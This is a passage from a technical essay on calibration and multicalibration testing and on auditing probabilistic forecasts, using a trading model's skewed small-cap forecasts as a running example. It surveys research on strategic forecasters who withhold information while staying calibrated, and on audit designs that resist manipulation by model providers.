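| Three linked quantities | 1/ε⁵ | 10 billion | 1,000 trillion |

The right-hand column matters for the trading model, since a five-point skew on 2% of cases is an error of 0.001. At 250,000 forecasts a year, collecting a million cases would take four years, and collecting a billion would take 4,000. The missing constants could change any of these figures substantially, so the table mainly shows how fast the requirements grow. Making the tolerance ten times smaller requires 100 times as much data at the top of the table and 1,000 times as much for multicalibration.

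Testing small caps for an error of 0.001 took only 39,000 forecasts, far fewer than even the million in the table's first row. The main reason is that only small caps, which are 2% of the cases, add random variation to the measured bias. The table's rates must also cover groups that include everyone, and they apply to the worst case, whereas a client who has found one skew has to correct only that one.

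### Tests that nearly coincide

Counting every test overstates the data requirement when many tests are almost the same. The family "companies smaller than s" contains a group for every possible cutoff s, but if 1,000 cutoffs are spaced 0.1% of cases apart, every group in the family differs from one of those 1,000 groups by at most 0.1% of cases. For a tolerance of about that size, the logarithm in the data requirement is ln 1,000, or about 7.

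Hu and colleagues showed that this kind of count determines how much data OI requires when the distinguishers use only the case and the outcome. They first assume that the learner knows how common each kind of case is and knows a class of predictors that contains the true one. Two distinguishers count as close if replacing one with the other would make little difference for any predictor in the class. The metric entropy is the logarithm of the number of distinguishers needed to have one close to every member of the family, and it gives the number of cases required, up to a factor of some power of 1/ε. Counting predictors instead, and using the distinguishers to measure how close they are, gives the same result up to a similar factor.

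The amount of data needed depends on how the class of distinguishers relates to what is already known about the true probabilities. Suppose we know the true probabilities for large companies, but those for small companies could be anything. Distinguishers that examine only large companies then require no data, while an equally rich set that examines only small companies requires as much data as learning every small company's probability.

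If the learner knows nothing in advance, the amount of data needed depends on the fat-shattering dimension of the distinguishers, which measures how many cases they can separate in every possible combination by a clear margin. Removing distinguishers never increases the amount of data needed in either of these settings. It can when the goal is to match the best predictor in a class that may not contain the truth, because the best predictor may look better with fewer distinguishers and so be harder to match.

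### How much a market record is worth

These results all assume independent cases drawn from a fixed distribution. A market record of thousands of forecasts may contain much less information than thousands of such cases would.

Correlated outcomes are the most obvious problem. If every pair of n outcomes has correlation ρ, together they give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. The trading model issues about 100 small-cap forecasts a week. The table treats different weeks as independent and assumes 50 trading weeks a year.

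| Correlation within a week | Value of one week's 100 forecasts | Value of a year's 5,000 | Enough for one test named in advance (785)? | Enough for 10,000 tests (2,900)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2,500 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | 9 | 460 | No | No |

Adding more stocks soon stops helping, because one week's forecasts never carry more information than 1/ρ independent forecasts. If all 2,000 small-cap forecasts in the original example were for the same week and the correlation ρ were 0.01, they would carry as much information as 95 independent forecasts. The five-point gap would shrink from more than four standard errors to about one. An auditor gains more from adding weeks, or from measuring each stock against its sector, than from adding stocks.

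Rare events reduce the information further. To detect a relative error of 10% in the forecasts for a rare event, an auditor needs about 785 events, regardless of how many forecasts that takes. The 13,635 A-rated corporate bonds in the Moody's study had a default frequency of 0.51%, which is about 70 defaults. Even if those defaults had been independent, an auditor could reliably detect only a relative error of a third or more. A tolerance weighted by mass can also allow large errors. With ε = 0.001 and a group of mass 0.02, a forecaster could give a default a probability of zero when its true probability was 5%.

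Some outcomes also arrive late. A model that forecasts one-year returns every day issues about 2,500 forecasts per stock in ten years, but those years contain only ten non-overlapping one-year periods. When a model forecasts whether a bond will default within five years, a default settles the forecast immediately, but survival settles it only when the five years end. After one year, every settled case is a default, so an auditor who counted only settled cases would conclude that even excellent forecasts were far too low. Waiting for the outcomes of all bonds issued in a given year avoids this bias, but by then the forecasts are five years old.

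Old outcomes are still useful for testing past forecasts, but they are less useful for correcting new ones if conditions have changed. Suppose a client estimates the skew on small caps by averaging recent errors, and the true skew drifts by half a point a month. With about 420 independent small-cap outcomes a month, averaging over too short a period gives a noisy estimate, and averaging over too long a period gives an outdated one. The typical error is smallest, at 1.6 points, when the client uses about three and a half months of data. Averaging over a longer period would make the estimate worse, so this client could not reliably correct a one-point skew even with decades of data.

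## What can a self-interested forecaster still gain while passing?

A forecaster who satisfies multicalibration exactly cannot skew the average forecast in any tested group, but can still withhold information about the cases inside it. A positive tolerance also allows some skew. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can also pass.

### Passing without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomize can stay calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing what produces them. The online methods described earlier build on this result.

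Later work extended this result to many tests at once. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, considered checking rules that depend on the past, such as "look only at days that follow two rainy days". For any list of such rules, even an infinite one, some forecasting method passes them all, whatever happens. The list can include every rule that a computer program could apply, although no program could then produce the forecasts. Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, proved a similar result for a tester who also sorts the forecasts into ranges. Their test is close to online multicalibration with groups defined by time and past outcomes.

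When economists call these tests manipulable, they mean that an ignorant forecaster can pass them. It does so by making its forecasts match the observed frequencies on every tested subset. An operator who wants small-cap forecasts to stay five points too high cannot use this method, because it would remove the skew. Passing is therefore good evidence against a lasting skew on the tested subsets, but not evidence that the forecaster knows more than past frequencies.

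A more sophisticated test of the same kind would not help. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) discusses tests that use only the forecasts and outcomes in a finite record. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test 95% of the time, one who doesn't know them can pass it almost as often. The proof uses the same minimax argument as the online methods, but shows only that a passing strategy exists, not how to find one.

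In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) avoid this result by requiring the forecaster to submit a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history, including histories that never occur. For 20 yes-or-no events in a row, that is about a million forecasts.

The tester lists outcome sequences so that every finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. For each listed sequence, the tester picks an opening long enough that, under the theory, outcomes are very unlikely to match it and then depart from the sequence. The theory fails if, however small the tester makes these probabilities, the real outcomes still match one of the openings and then depart from its sequence. A correct theory almost never fails, because the tester can make the sum of these probabilities as small as they like. But however an ignorant forecaster randomizes, some outcome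 sequences make the forecaster's theory fail with certainty.

Olszewski and Sandroni also give a version of their test that can reject a theory after finitely many outcomes. They do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth, and they do not recommend the test.

A contract can sometimes separate forecasters who can learn from those who cannot. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026), the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose the payment is 45, the penalty is 100, and an event has a probability of either 3/4 or 1/4. A forecaster who finds the two probabilities equally plausible expects to pay the penalty half the time and lose 5 on average, so it declines the contract. A forecaster who can run a pilot study that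 identifies the right probability three times in four expects to pay the penalty only 3/8 of the time and gain 7.5 on average, minus the cost of the study.

This contract does not deter an ignorant but confident forecaster. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every ignorant forecaster and attract every expert. If experts cannot learn more than they already know, a contract that all of them would accept does not deter any ignorant forecaster.

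### Blurring without shifting the average

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities has more to gain. Jain and Perchet study such a forecaster, whose user tests the forecasts for calibration. While the forecaster passes, the user takes each forecast at face value and acts on it. When the forecaster fails, the user ignores the forecasts and the forecaster incurs a penalty large enough that failing often is never worthwhile.

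In the rain example, the true probability is always 0.80 or 0.20, equally often. The coarse forecaster says 0.60 or 0.40. To stay calibrated in the long run, it can say 0.60 on two thirds of the 0.80 days and one third of the 0.20 days, because 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.60, and say 0.40 on the rest. The extreme forecaster, who says 1.00 or 0.00, cannot pass in the long run because no mixture of 0.80 days and 0.20 days has rain every time or never.

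The coarse forecasts are a mean-preserving contraction of the true probabilities, which means that they have the same average but are less spread out. In general, suppose a share λᵢ of cases has true probability pᵢ, and the forecaster gives a fraction Gᵢⱼ of those cases the forecast fⱼ. The share of all cases with forecast fⱼ is then

νⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼ

and calibration requires the forecast to equal the average true probability of the cases that receive it:

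fⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼpᵢ / νⱼ

Jain and Perchet prove that a calibrated forecaster's forecasts always form such a contraction when the process has stable long-run frequencies. Conversely, the forecaster can achieve any contraction that uses finitely many forecast values. The forecaster's best payoff is therefore the same as in Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic model in which the sender publicly commits to a rule for revealing information instead of facing a calibration test.

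One application is to a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be high or low. The market stays in the same state from one day to the next with probability 0.95, so the true probability of a high market is always 0.95 or 0.05. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. For suitable weights on these two aims, the platform does best by announcing 0.85 or 0.15. When the truth is 0.95, it announces 0.85 eight times in nine and 0.15 otherwise, and it does the reverse when the truth is 0.05. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected squared error is 0.1275, compared with 0.0475 for announcing the true probabilities.

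A platform that cared more about reputation would give more precise forecasts, and might want to forecast 0 and 1. Calibration prevents this because calibrated forecasts can't lie outside the range of the true probabilities.

Whether a forecaster gains from blurring depends on how its payoff changes with the forecast. A broker whose income rises faster and faster as forecasts move away from one half does best by telling the truth, since calibration rules out exaggeration and blurring would only reduce trading. A seller whose clients buy when the forecast is above some cutoff can gain a lot from blurring.

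Suppose clients of the trading model need a win probability of at least 0.55 to cover their costs, and the operator wants them to buy as many small caps as possible. Of the 2,000 small caps, 1,000 are strong, with a true probability of 0.60, and 1,000 are weak, with 0.30. If the operator is truthful, clients buy the 1,000 strong ones. But it can also give 0.55 to all the strong stocks and 200 weak ones, because

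(1,000 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.30) / 1,200 = 0.55

and truthfully give 0.30 to the other 800. Clients then buy 1,200 small caps, and the forecasts pass any calibration test on small caps, however much data the auditor has.

Jain and Perchet also compare this with what an ignorant forecaster can gain. If the process is a Markov chain, in which the next outcome depends only on a fixed number of recent ones, an ignorant forecaster can guarantee roughly what it would earn by always announcing the long-run average. For the small caps that average is 0.45, and clients would buy none. A self-interested forecaster therefore benefits from knowledge partly by withholding it.

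### What testing groups removes

Under multicalibration, the same reasoning applies within each group, so the forecasts in each group are a mean-preserving contraction of that group's true probabilities. The operator can give the same forecast to cases in a group with different true probabilities, but can't use cases outside the group to offset the resulting errors.

This matters a great deal in the example. Suppose the model also covers at least 4,000 larger companies with a true probability of 0.60. If the auditor tests only all assets together, the operator can give 0.55 to those 4,000 and to all 2,000 small caps, whose average is 0.45:

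(4,000 × 0.60 + 2,000 × 0.45) / 6,000 = 0.55

The table shows the largest number of small caps the operator can get clients to buy under different tests with zero tolerance. The last column compares the expected number of wins among those small caps with the number clients need to break even.

| Groups that the auditor tests | Small caps that clients buy | Average true probability | Expected wins minus break-even |
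|---|---|---|---|
| All assets together | 2,000 | 0.45 | −200 |
| Also small caps | 1,200 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Also strong and weak small caps separately | 1,000 | 0.60 | +50 |

Testing small caps removes the skew and most of the extra sales, but the operator can still mix 200 weak stocks with the strong ones. Preventing this requires groups that separate strong stocks from weak ones, and the operator may be the only one who knows which are which. Even with groups based on its positions, the operator could still mix weak and strong stocks among those it owns.

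### Spending the tolerance

Real tests allow some error, and a forecaster can exploit that tolerance. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how to do so when the forecaster knows the true probabilities and the user trusts any forecaster whose expected calibration error (ECE) is at most ε. The main result assumes that the forecaster's payoff depends only on the forecast, through the action the user takes in response.

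Under these conditions, some best strategy divides the forecasts into up to three ranges:

- In the lowest range, forecasts are too low or exactly right.
- In the middle range, they are perfectly calibrated.
- In the highest range, they are too high or exactly right.

Some of these ranges may be empty. For example, a forecaster who only wants to sell gains nothing from forecasts that are too low.

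The forecaster uses its error budget where each unit of error raises its payoff most. In the top and bottom ranges, the payoff therefore rises at the same rate per unit of error at every forecast. If the rate were higher at one forecast than at another, the forecaster could gain by moving some of the error there.

When the user has two choices, such as buying or not, the forecaster's strategy is to start with the cases that have the highest true probabilities and give them all exactly the forecast at which the user becomes willing to buy. It then adds the next most probable cases until the error budget runs out, and forecasts the rest truthfully. With a budget of zero, this is the blending described above.

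For the small caps, let w be the weak stocks forecast at 0.55, as a share of all small caps. The strong half is understated by 0.05 and the weak stocks are overstated by 0.25, so the budget runs out when

0.25w − 0.5 × 0.05 = ε

which gives w = 0.1 + 4ε. Every percentage point of tolerance adds 80 stocks, until clients are buying all of them. The table measures the tolerance both within small caps and weighted by their 2% share of all forecasts.

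| ECE allowed within small caps | Same tolerance weighted by mass | Small caps that clients buy | Expected wins minus break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1,280 | −20 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 1,600 | −100 |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 2,000 | −200 |

At a weighted tolerance of 0.002, testing small caps no longer protects clients at all. The operator can sell them every small cap, as it could when the auditor tested only the overall forecasts. Even at 0.001, clients would do better not to buy.

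A smaller tolerance usually helps the user, but not always. Feng and Tang construct an example in which the user does better under a small positive tolerance than under perfect calibration, because the tolerance changes which forecasts suit the forecaster best. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the forecaster's best strategy when calibration error is measured by ECE, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would have little trouble computing it. They leave multicalibration for future work but expect their computational results to extend to it.

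A forecaster who follows this strategy may not look suspicious. Feng and Tang point out that ordinary neural networks often show the same pattern, with forecasts that are too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. They suggest that their theory may explain this, but acknowledge that real training objectives may not fit their assumptions.

### Calibration for particular decisions

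Some users only need forecasts that are reliable for the decisions they make. Tang, Fang and colleagues (*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, 2025) study forecasters who satisfy decision calibration, which requires the average forecast to match the average outcome among all cases in which the user would choose a given action. For clients who either buy or don't, an auditor would check just two averages, one for forecasts of at least 0.55 and one for lower forecasts.

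Decision calibration allows errors that full calibration would catch. The operator could forecast 0.50 for some of the 800 weak stocks that clients do not buy and 0.10 for an equal number of the rest, since the average forecast would still be 0.30. This would not change what these clients do, but it could mislead a client with a different cutoff or one who invests more when the forecast is higher.

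Decision calibration, the weaker condition, does not give the forecaster much more influence over the users the auditor tests it for. Tang and colleagues note that anyone can convert decision-calibrated forecasts into approximately calibrated ones that lead those users to the same actions. However, to protect users with different cutoffs, the auditor has to test each cutoff.

Tang and colleagues also show that a forecaster can exploit what calibration allows without knowing the true probabilities. Their algorithm searches a finite set of candidate models for the random mixture that benefits the forecaster most while staying decision-calibrated. The number of past cases it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of models and does not depend on how many kinds of case exist. With a single user, the forecaster does about as well as one who knows the full distribution but must choose from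 the same set of decision-calibrated predictors.

The examples are benign. A government agency might forecast growing conditions so that farmers plant a wider variety of crops. The same algorithm would also work for an operator who wants to sell small-cap stocks.

### What users are guaranteed

Jain and Perchet prove that a user who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run. This means that, for each forecast value, no single action would have earned more on average across the cases that received that forecast. For example, clients who buy 1,200 small caps at a forecast of 0.55 break even, and they would have done no better by refusing all 1,200.

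A no-regret guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee of getting everything the forecaster knows. With truthful forecasts, the same clients would have been 50 wins above break-even. The operator erases that gain by blending in 200 weak stocks, which leaves clients exactly where they would be without the forecasts. It can't push them lower without breaking calibration on small caps. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) gives the classical argument that persuasion cannot hurt a rational user because the user can always ignore the message.

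Ordinary calibration gives this guarantee only over all cases together. In the example where the auditor tested only the overall forecasts, clients who bought every asset at 0.55 would break even, but those who bought only small caps would be 200 wins short. Multicalibration extends the guarantee to every tested group, so it also covers clients who buy only small caps.

The possible regret grows in proportion to the tolerance. Feng and Tang cite a result by Hu and Wu that recalibrating the forecasts cannot improve a user's average payoff by more than twice the ECE. For the small caps, the loss equals the ECE. At an ECE of 0.05, clients fall short by 0.05 wins per stock, or 100 wins on 2,000 stocks.

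Users who learn from experience instead of running the calibration test can do worse. Jain and Perchet consider a user who tracks each action's total payoff after each forecast and mostly chooses the action with the highest total. The forecaster uses two messages, "low" and "high". It is honest for the first half of the game, saying "low" when the true probability is 0.20 and "high" when it is 0.80, and then swaps the messages for the second half.

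In the second half, the true probability after a "low" message is 0.80, but the user still relies on the whole record, in which the event has so far followed "low" only 20% of the time. That frequency rises slowly toward 50%. Once it passes 25%, one eleventh of the way through the second half, the user switches to an action that fits the accumulated record but not the current probability. In this example, that action is very profitable for the forecaster, whose average payoff over the whole game is 28/11, or about 2.55, compared with at most 2 against a user who tests calibration.

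A test on time windows would expose the swap, since both messages have the wrong meaning throughout the second half. A user who relied more on recent outcomes would also adapt faster.

### What exposes withheld information

Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make truthful forecasting the best strategy. Accuracy scores are an obvious candidate, because they penalize blurring. One of them is the Brier score, which is the average squared error. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain that it is the sum of two parts:

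Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is like the ECE, but with each gap squared. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes among cases with the same forecast, so it is low when the forecaster sorts cases well. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry days and one who always says 0.5 are both calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), the log loss splits into two parts in the same way.

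For the small caps, truthful forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.225, while blending in the 200 weak stocks raises it to 0.2325. The higher score alone is not evidence that the forecaster withheld information, because an auditor who doesn't know the true probabilities cannot tell that 0.225 was possible, and a forecaster who withholds nothing can also score poorly on hard cases.

A rival forecaster provides the missing benchmark. If the rival announced the true probabilities for the 2,000 small caps, the operator's total squared error would be about 15 higher than the rival's. The standard deviation of this difference is only 3.6 if outcomes are independent, so the gap would be clear.

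A rival's forecasts can also define groups for a multicalibration test. Suppose a rival gives weak small caps forecasts below 0.40, and the auditor tests the 200 stocks that the rival puts below 0.40 and the operator puts at 0.55. The operator's forecasts for this group are 25 percentage points too high on average, about seven standard errors. Once the auditor can add the information the operator withheld to the record, the effect of withholding it can be detected like any other skew. The auditor still can't detect the withholding of information that only the operator has, or that rivals have the same reason to withhold.

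Users can also correct and combine forecasts automatically. Foster and Hart's simplest method replaces each forecast with how often the event happened in the past when the forecaster gave that forecast. In the long run, this removes the calibration error without worsening the refinement score, whatever the sequence of events. With two forecasters, the user takes the past frequency for each pair of forecasts, and does at least as well as with either forecaster's corrected forecasts alone.

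The method needs a lot of data. If two forecasters use ten values each, there are 100 pairs, and after 5,000 small-cap forecasts Foster and Hart's sharper bound still allows an excess Brier score of almost 0.05. That is more than six times the 0.0075 that the operator's blending adds. The bound covers the worst case, so the method may do much better in practice.

Correcting a single forecaster takes fewer comparisons, and it can make using the allowed calibration error backfire. At an ECE of 0.05, the operator gives 0.55 to 1,600 small caps, of which only 48.75% win. A client who tracks that frequency will eventually stop buying at 0.55, and the operator will lose all those sales, including those of the strong stocks. At an ECE of 0.01, the win rate is only 1.6 points below 55%, which is hard to distinguish from chance over 1,280 stocks. Correction cannot undo a perfectly calibrated blend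 of strong and weak stocks, because 55% of the stocks given 0.55 already win.

Clients could instead pay the operator for accuracy. Reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected Brier score, so a large enough reward for a low score makes honesty the operator's best strategy. In the example, blending lets the operator sell 200 more stocks and adds 15 to the total squared error. To prevent it, clients would have to pay the operator more than the profit on 13 sales for each unit of squared error avoided. If the operator has large positions in small caps, that could cost clients far more than the forecasts are worth.

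## Which forecasts must the auditor see?

The auditor should see every forecast that clients receive, in a record that the forecaster cannot change once the outcomes are known. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability both assume that the tested forecasts represent the ones people act on. If they don't, even perfect calibration on the tested forecasts gives little protection.

### Why predictable checks fail

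Suppose the auditor checks a fraction s of the small-cap forecasts. The average skew on all of them is

s × (skew on checked forecasts) + (1 − s) × (skew on unchecked forecasts)

If the auditor chooses at random after the operator has issued the forecasts, the checked and unchecked forecasts differ only by chance. But if the operator can guess which 5% the auditor will check, it can forecast those honestly and keep the five-point skew on the rest. The auditor then measures no skew, although the average across all forecasts is still 4.75 points, and gathering more outcomes for the checked cases would not reveal it.

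Regulators have run into this problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads those searches returned. The regulators' searches therefore gave too favorable a picture of the ads that users saw.

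A company can also change its model after an audit. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much the company can change if it must keep only the decisions that the auditor checked. With two groups of 1,000 people and half of each group approved, the company can later approve 95% of one group and 5% of the other, even if the auditor chooses the best 100 people to check. Larger audits shrink this gap but don't close it until the auditor has checked nearly everyone whose decision matters.

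### Complete records, random samples and direct queries

| Design | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, time-stamped record | No large skew on the tested groups in anything the forecaster issued during the period | Whether the record matches what clients received |
| Random sample of that record | The same, with a larger margin of error | Skew on small groups or in short periods |
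| Direct queries | How the predictor that answers behaves, even on invented cases | Whether that predictor issues the clients' forecasts |

A record has to be complete because a few missing entries can hide a skew. In the original example, the model gave 2,000 small caps a forecast of 0.60, and 1,100 of them won. If the operator dropped 167 of the 900 losses, 60% of the remaining 1,833 would be wins, and the forecasts would look calibrated. To prevent this, the operator can number its forecasts and publish a cryptographic hash of each day's file before the outcomes are known. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and the published hash would no longer match the file if anyone altered or removed an entry.

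A random sample makes sense when outcomes take a lot of work to establish, for example when an expert has to judge each case. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to reduce the auditor's work further. The model's owner evaluates a large number of cases, and the auditor rechecks only a few. To catch a claim that is off by g, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations, while estimating the figure from a random sample generally takes on the order of 1/g². If g is 0.01, that is roughly 100 evaluations instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

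Direct queries let the auditor run tests that a record cannot support, such as the name-removal test. But an invented company has no outcome to compare with the forecast, so queries alone cannot test calibration. The auditor can use queries to find a suspicious group and then check that group's calibration in the record.

The operator might also use one model to answer the auditor and another to serve clients. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor could detect substituted answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and replaced some answers with the same classifier's answers to other inputs. A detector given only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing. Given the classifier's raw scores and all its internal layers, it ranked a substituted answer as more suspicious than an original one about 69% of the time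 on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

A stronger remedy uses cryptography. The operator publishes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. With each forecast, the operator then provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the forecast but reveals nothing else about the model. This prevents the operator from switching models, though the committed model may itself be skewed.

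### What a 5% sample can detect

The trading model issues 250,000 forecasts a year, and 5,000 of them are for small caps. A random 5% sample of the year's forecasts contains about 250 small-cap forecasts. By the sample-size formula used earlier, one test on n independent outcomes has an 80% chance of detecting a skew of 1.4 / √n.

| | Complete record | Random 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Small-cap forecasts in a year | 5,000 | 250 |
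| Smallest detectable skew, one test named in advance | 2.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Smallest detectable skew, 10,000 tests | 3.8 points | 17.1 points |
| Time needed to detect a five-point skew with one test | 39 trading days | About 3 years |

Checking only a twentieth of the record increases the smallest detectable skew by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The increase is smaller if outcomes are correlated. If outcomes in the same week had a correlation of 0.1, the smallest detectable skew would be 6.5 points with the complete record and 10.5 points with the sample.

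With the same 12,500 checks, the auditor can also bring the detectable small-cap skew back down to 2.0 points by checking all 5,000 small caps and about 3% of everything else. But an operator who knew these rates in advance would have a reason to move its skew to the assets that the auditor samples lightly.

An auditor of stock forecasts has little reason to test only a sample, because prices are public and a computer can compare 250,000 forecasts with outcomes with little computation. Random checks are more useful for verifying the record. Suppose the operator sent clients skewed forecasts for all 5,000 small caps but recorded honest ones. An auditor who compared 149 random entries with the clients' copies would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. This check needs far fewer cases than measuring a skew, because chance doesn't cause mismatches between two copies of a forecast.

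### Audits that resist manipulation

Yan and Zhang (2022) began research on manipulation-proof auditing with *Active Fairness Auditing*. They consider an auditor who queries a yes-or-no classifier to estimate its demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. The company can replace the classifier after the audit, but the new one must come from a class of models known to the auditor and give the same answers to the auditor's queries. An audit is manipulation-proof with tolerance ε if every permitted replacement has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

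A random sample can give an accurate estimate without being manipulation-proof. In an example from Yan and Zhang, the auditor queries a random half of one group and estimates its approval rate correctly. If the class of models can produce any pattern of decisions, the company can then change its decisions for the other half and shift the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. A simpler class of models limits such changes. For linear classifiers, under favorable conditions, an auditor can learn almost the whole model from a number of queries that grows only with log(1/ε).

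Most modern models are much more flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any data, no query strategy beats random sampling. The answer in one case then gives no information about any other, so only the number of people checked in each group matters. The parity gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2, and an audit narrows the possible range to

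2 − (share of one group checked + share of the other group checked)

Checking 5% of each group leaves a range of 1.9. Random sampling is therefore the best available strategy, but it gives almost no protection against later changes.

In experiments on three data sets, the models an honest company would choose for accuracy were often easy to audit. But switching to the settings that were hardest to audit usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send queries.

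The 2026 proposal hides the queries from the company:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers.
3. The auditor reads the answers for a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries someone looks up in a database.

The company never learns which cases are in the subset, so it cannot tailor its answers to them. In an ordinary audit of 400 people divided equally between two groups, the company can hide a gap of 0.01 by changing two answers. The auditor also includes some cases whose real answers it knows from another source, so it may catch the company changing an answer.

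Godinot and colleagues estimated how much hidden queries help an auditor catch a company that wants to hide half of its gap. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 0.164. In an ordinary audit, the company had to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and an auditor with 50 known cases would catch it 68% of the time. With hidden queries, the company had to change 156 of 2,778 answers, and the auditor would catch it 90% of the time.

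Much of this improvement depends on the company being cautious. The 156 changes remove the entire gap from the candidate set, so the company is very likely to pass. Removing half of the gap would take about 78 changes, or 2.8% of the answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit. A company that accepted a roughly even chance of failing would therefore be no easier to catch changing answers. The method also did poorly when one group was small and the gap was narrow. On a data set of hateful posts, 50 known cases gave less than a 3% chance of detection.

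### What carries over to calibration

These results concern fairness measures of classifiers, mainly demographic parity, which depends only on the model's answers, so a company can calculate before replying whether its answers will pass. Calibration also depends on outcomes, which nobody knows when a forecast about the future is made. The trading model's operator therefore can't choose forecasts that are certain to pass. If it knows which cases the auditor will check, it can exploit that mainly by giving honest forecasts on those cases and skewing the rest.

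The result on flexible models applies to calibration if the auditor queries a model that clients will use later, since a flexible model can give any forecast in cases the auditor did not query. It doesn't apply to a random sample from a fixed record, because the operator has already issued those forecasts and cannot replace them. Ordinary sampling theory is enough for such a sample.

Hidden queries could help if the operator refuses to hand over its complete record. The operator could commit to all its forecasts, then let the auditor retrieve 5% of them without learning which ones the auditor chose. Godinot and colleagues expect their method to extend to measures that use outcomes, but they leave continuous outputs, such as probabilities, for future work.

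The auditor also needs test data that the provider has not seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines cryptographic schemes that certify a model's accuracy or fairness without revealing the model. If the provider knew the test data beforehand, it could obtain a certificate for more than 99% accuracy with a model that scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. The paper proposes that the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws new test data.

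Forecasts about future events meet this condition if the forecaster records them in time. Queries about last year's stocks do not, because the operator may have trained the model on those outcomes.

### Should the auditor publish the groups?

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who judges a platform's honesty by comparing its answers with reference data. They argue that the auditor should keep the standard of comparison secret, and prove that a platform that knows this standard can always give answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist.

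Publishing a group family is less dangerous because it doesn't reveal the outcomes. To pass the audit on a published group, the forecaster still has to be calibrated on it, which is what the auditor wants. Publication also lets an honest forecaster train for calibration on those groups, and clients can see which groups the guarantee covers.

Publishing the groups shows the operator where it can place a skew, as when it used stocks it had sold to pass a test on an old list of holdings. Groups that match its current positions are safer to publish, because it can offset a skew within them only by using assets in which it has a stake.

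Complete secrecy creates a different problem, because an auditor who can choose groups after seeing the outcomes will always find one that looks skewed by chance. One solution is to publish the definition of calibration error, the tolerance, the smallest group covered and a core list of groups, but withhold some others. Before the forecasts begin, the auditor publishes a commitment to the withheld groups, just as the operator would commit to a model. When the auditor later reveals them, everyone can verify that it did not choose them to fit the outcomes. The auditor then needs new secret groups for the next period.

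### What a complete record can miss

The operator may give clients different forecasts. Suppose it tells one client in ten that a small cap has a 0.60 chance of winning and tells the others the true figure, 0.55. If the record has one entry per stock, it may contain only the honest forecast. Even if it includes every client's copy, the average skew is half a percentage point. That is far too small to detect in a year, because extra copies of a forecast add no new outcomes. The record should therefore identify the recipient, and the auditor should test groups of clients separately. Clients can also compare their forecasts for the same stock at the same time, which requires no outcomes.

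An auditor needs a source that the operator does not control. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor who relies only on the platform's own interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The second source need not be perfect. In one experiment, the paper's method detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, even though it inferred people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy. But the platform must not supply the information the auditor uses to judge the second source's reliability. For the trading model, clients' saved forecasts could serve as the second source.

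An audit can also miss cases where the operator issues no forecast. Suppose 1,000 small caps have a true probability of 0.60 and another 1,000 have 0.30, and the operator issues accurate forecasts only for the first group. The issued forecasts are calibrated, but clients who assume the other small caps are similar will overestimate their probability by 30 points. An auditor can agree with the operator in advance on a list of stocks to cover, and count each missing forecast as 0.45, the small-cap average. The 1,000 missing forecasts would then be 15 points too high, more than nine standard errors.

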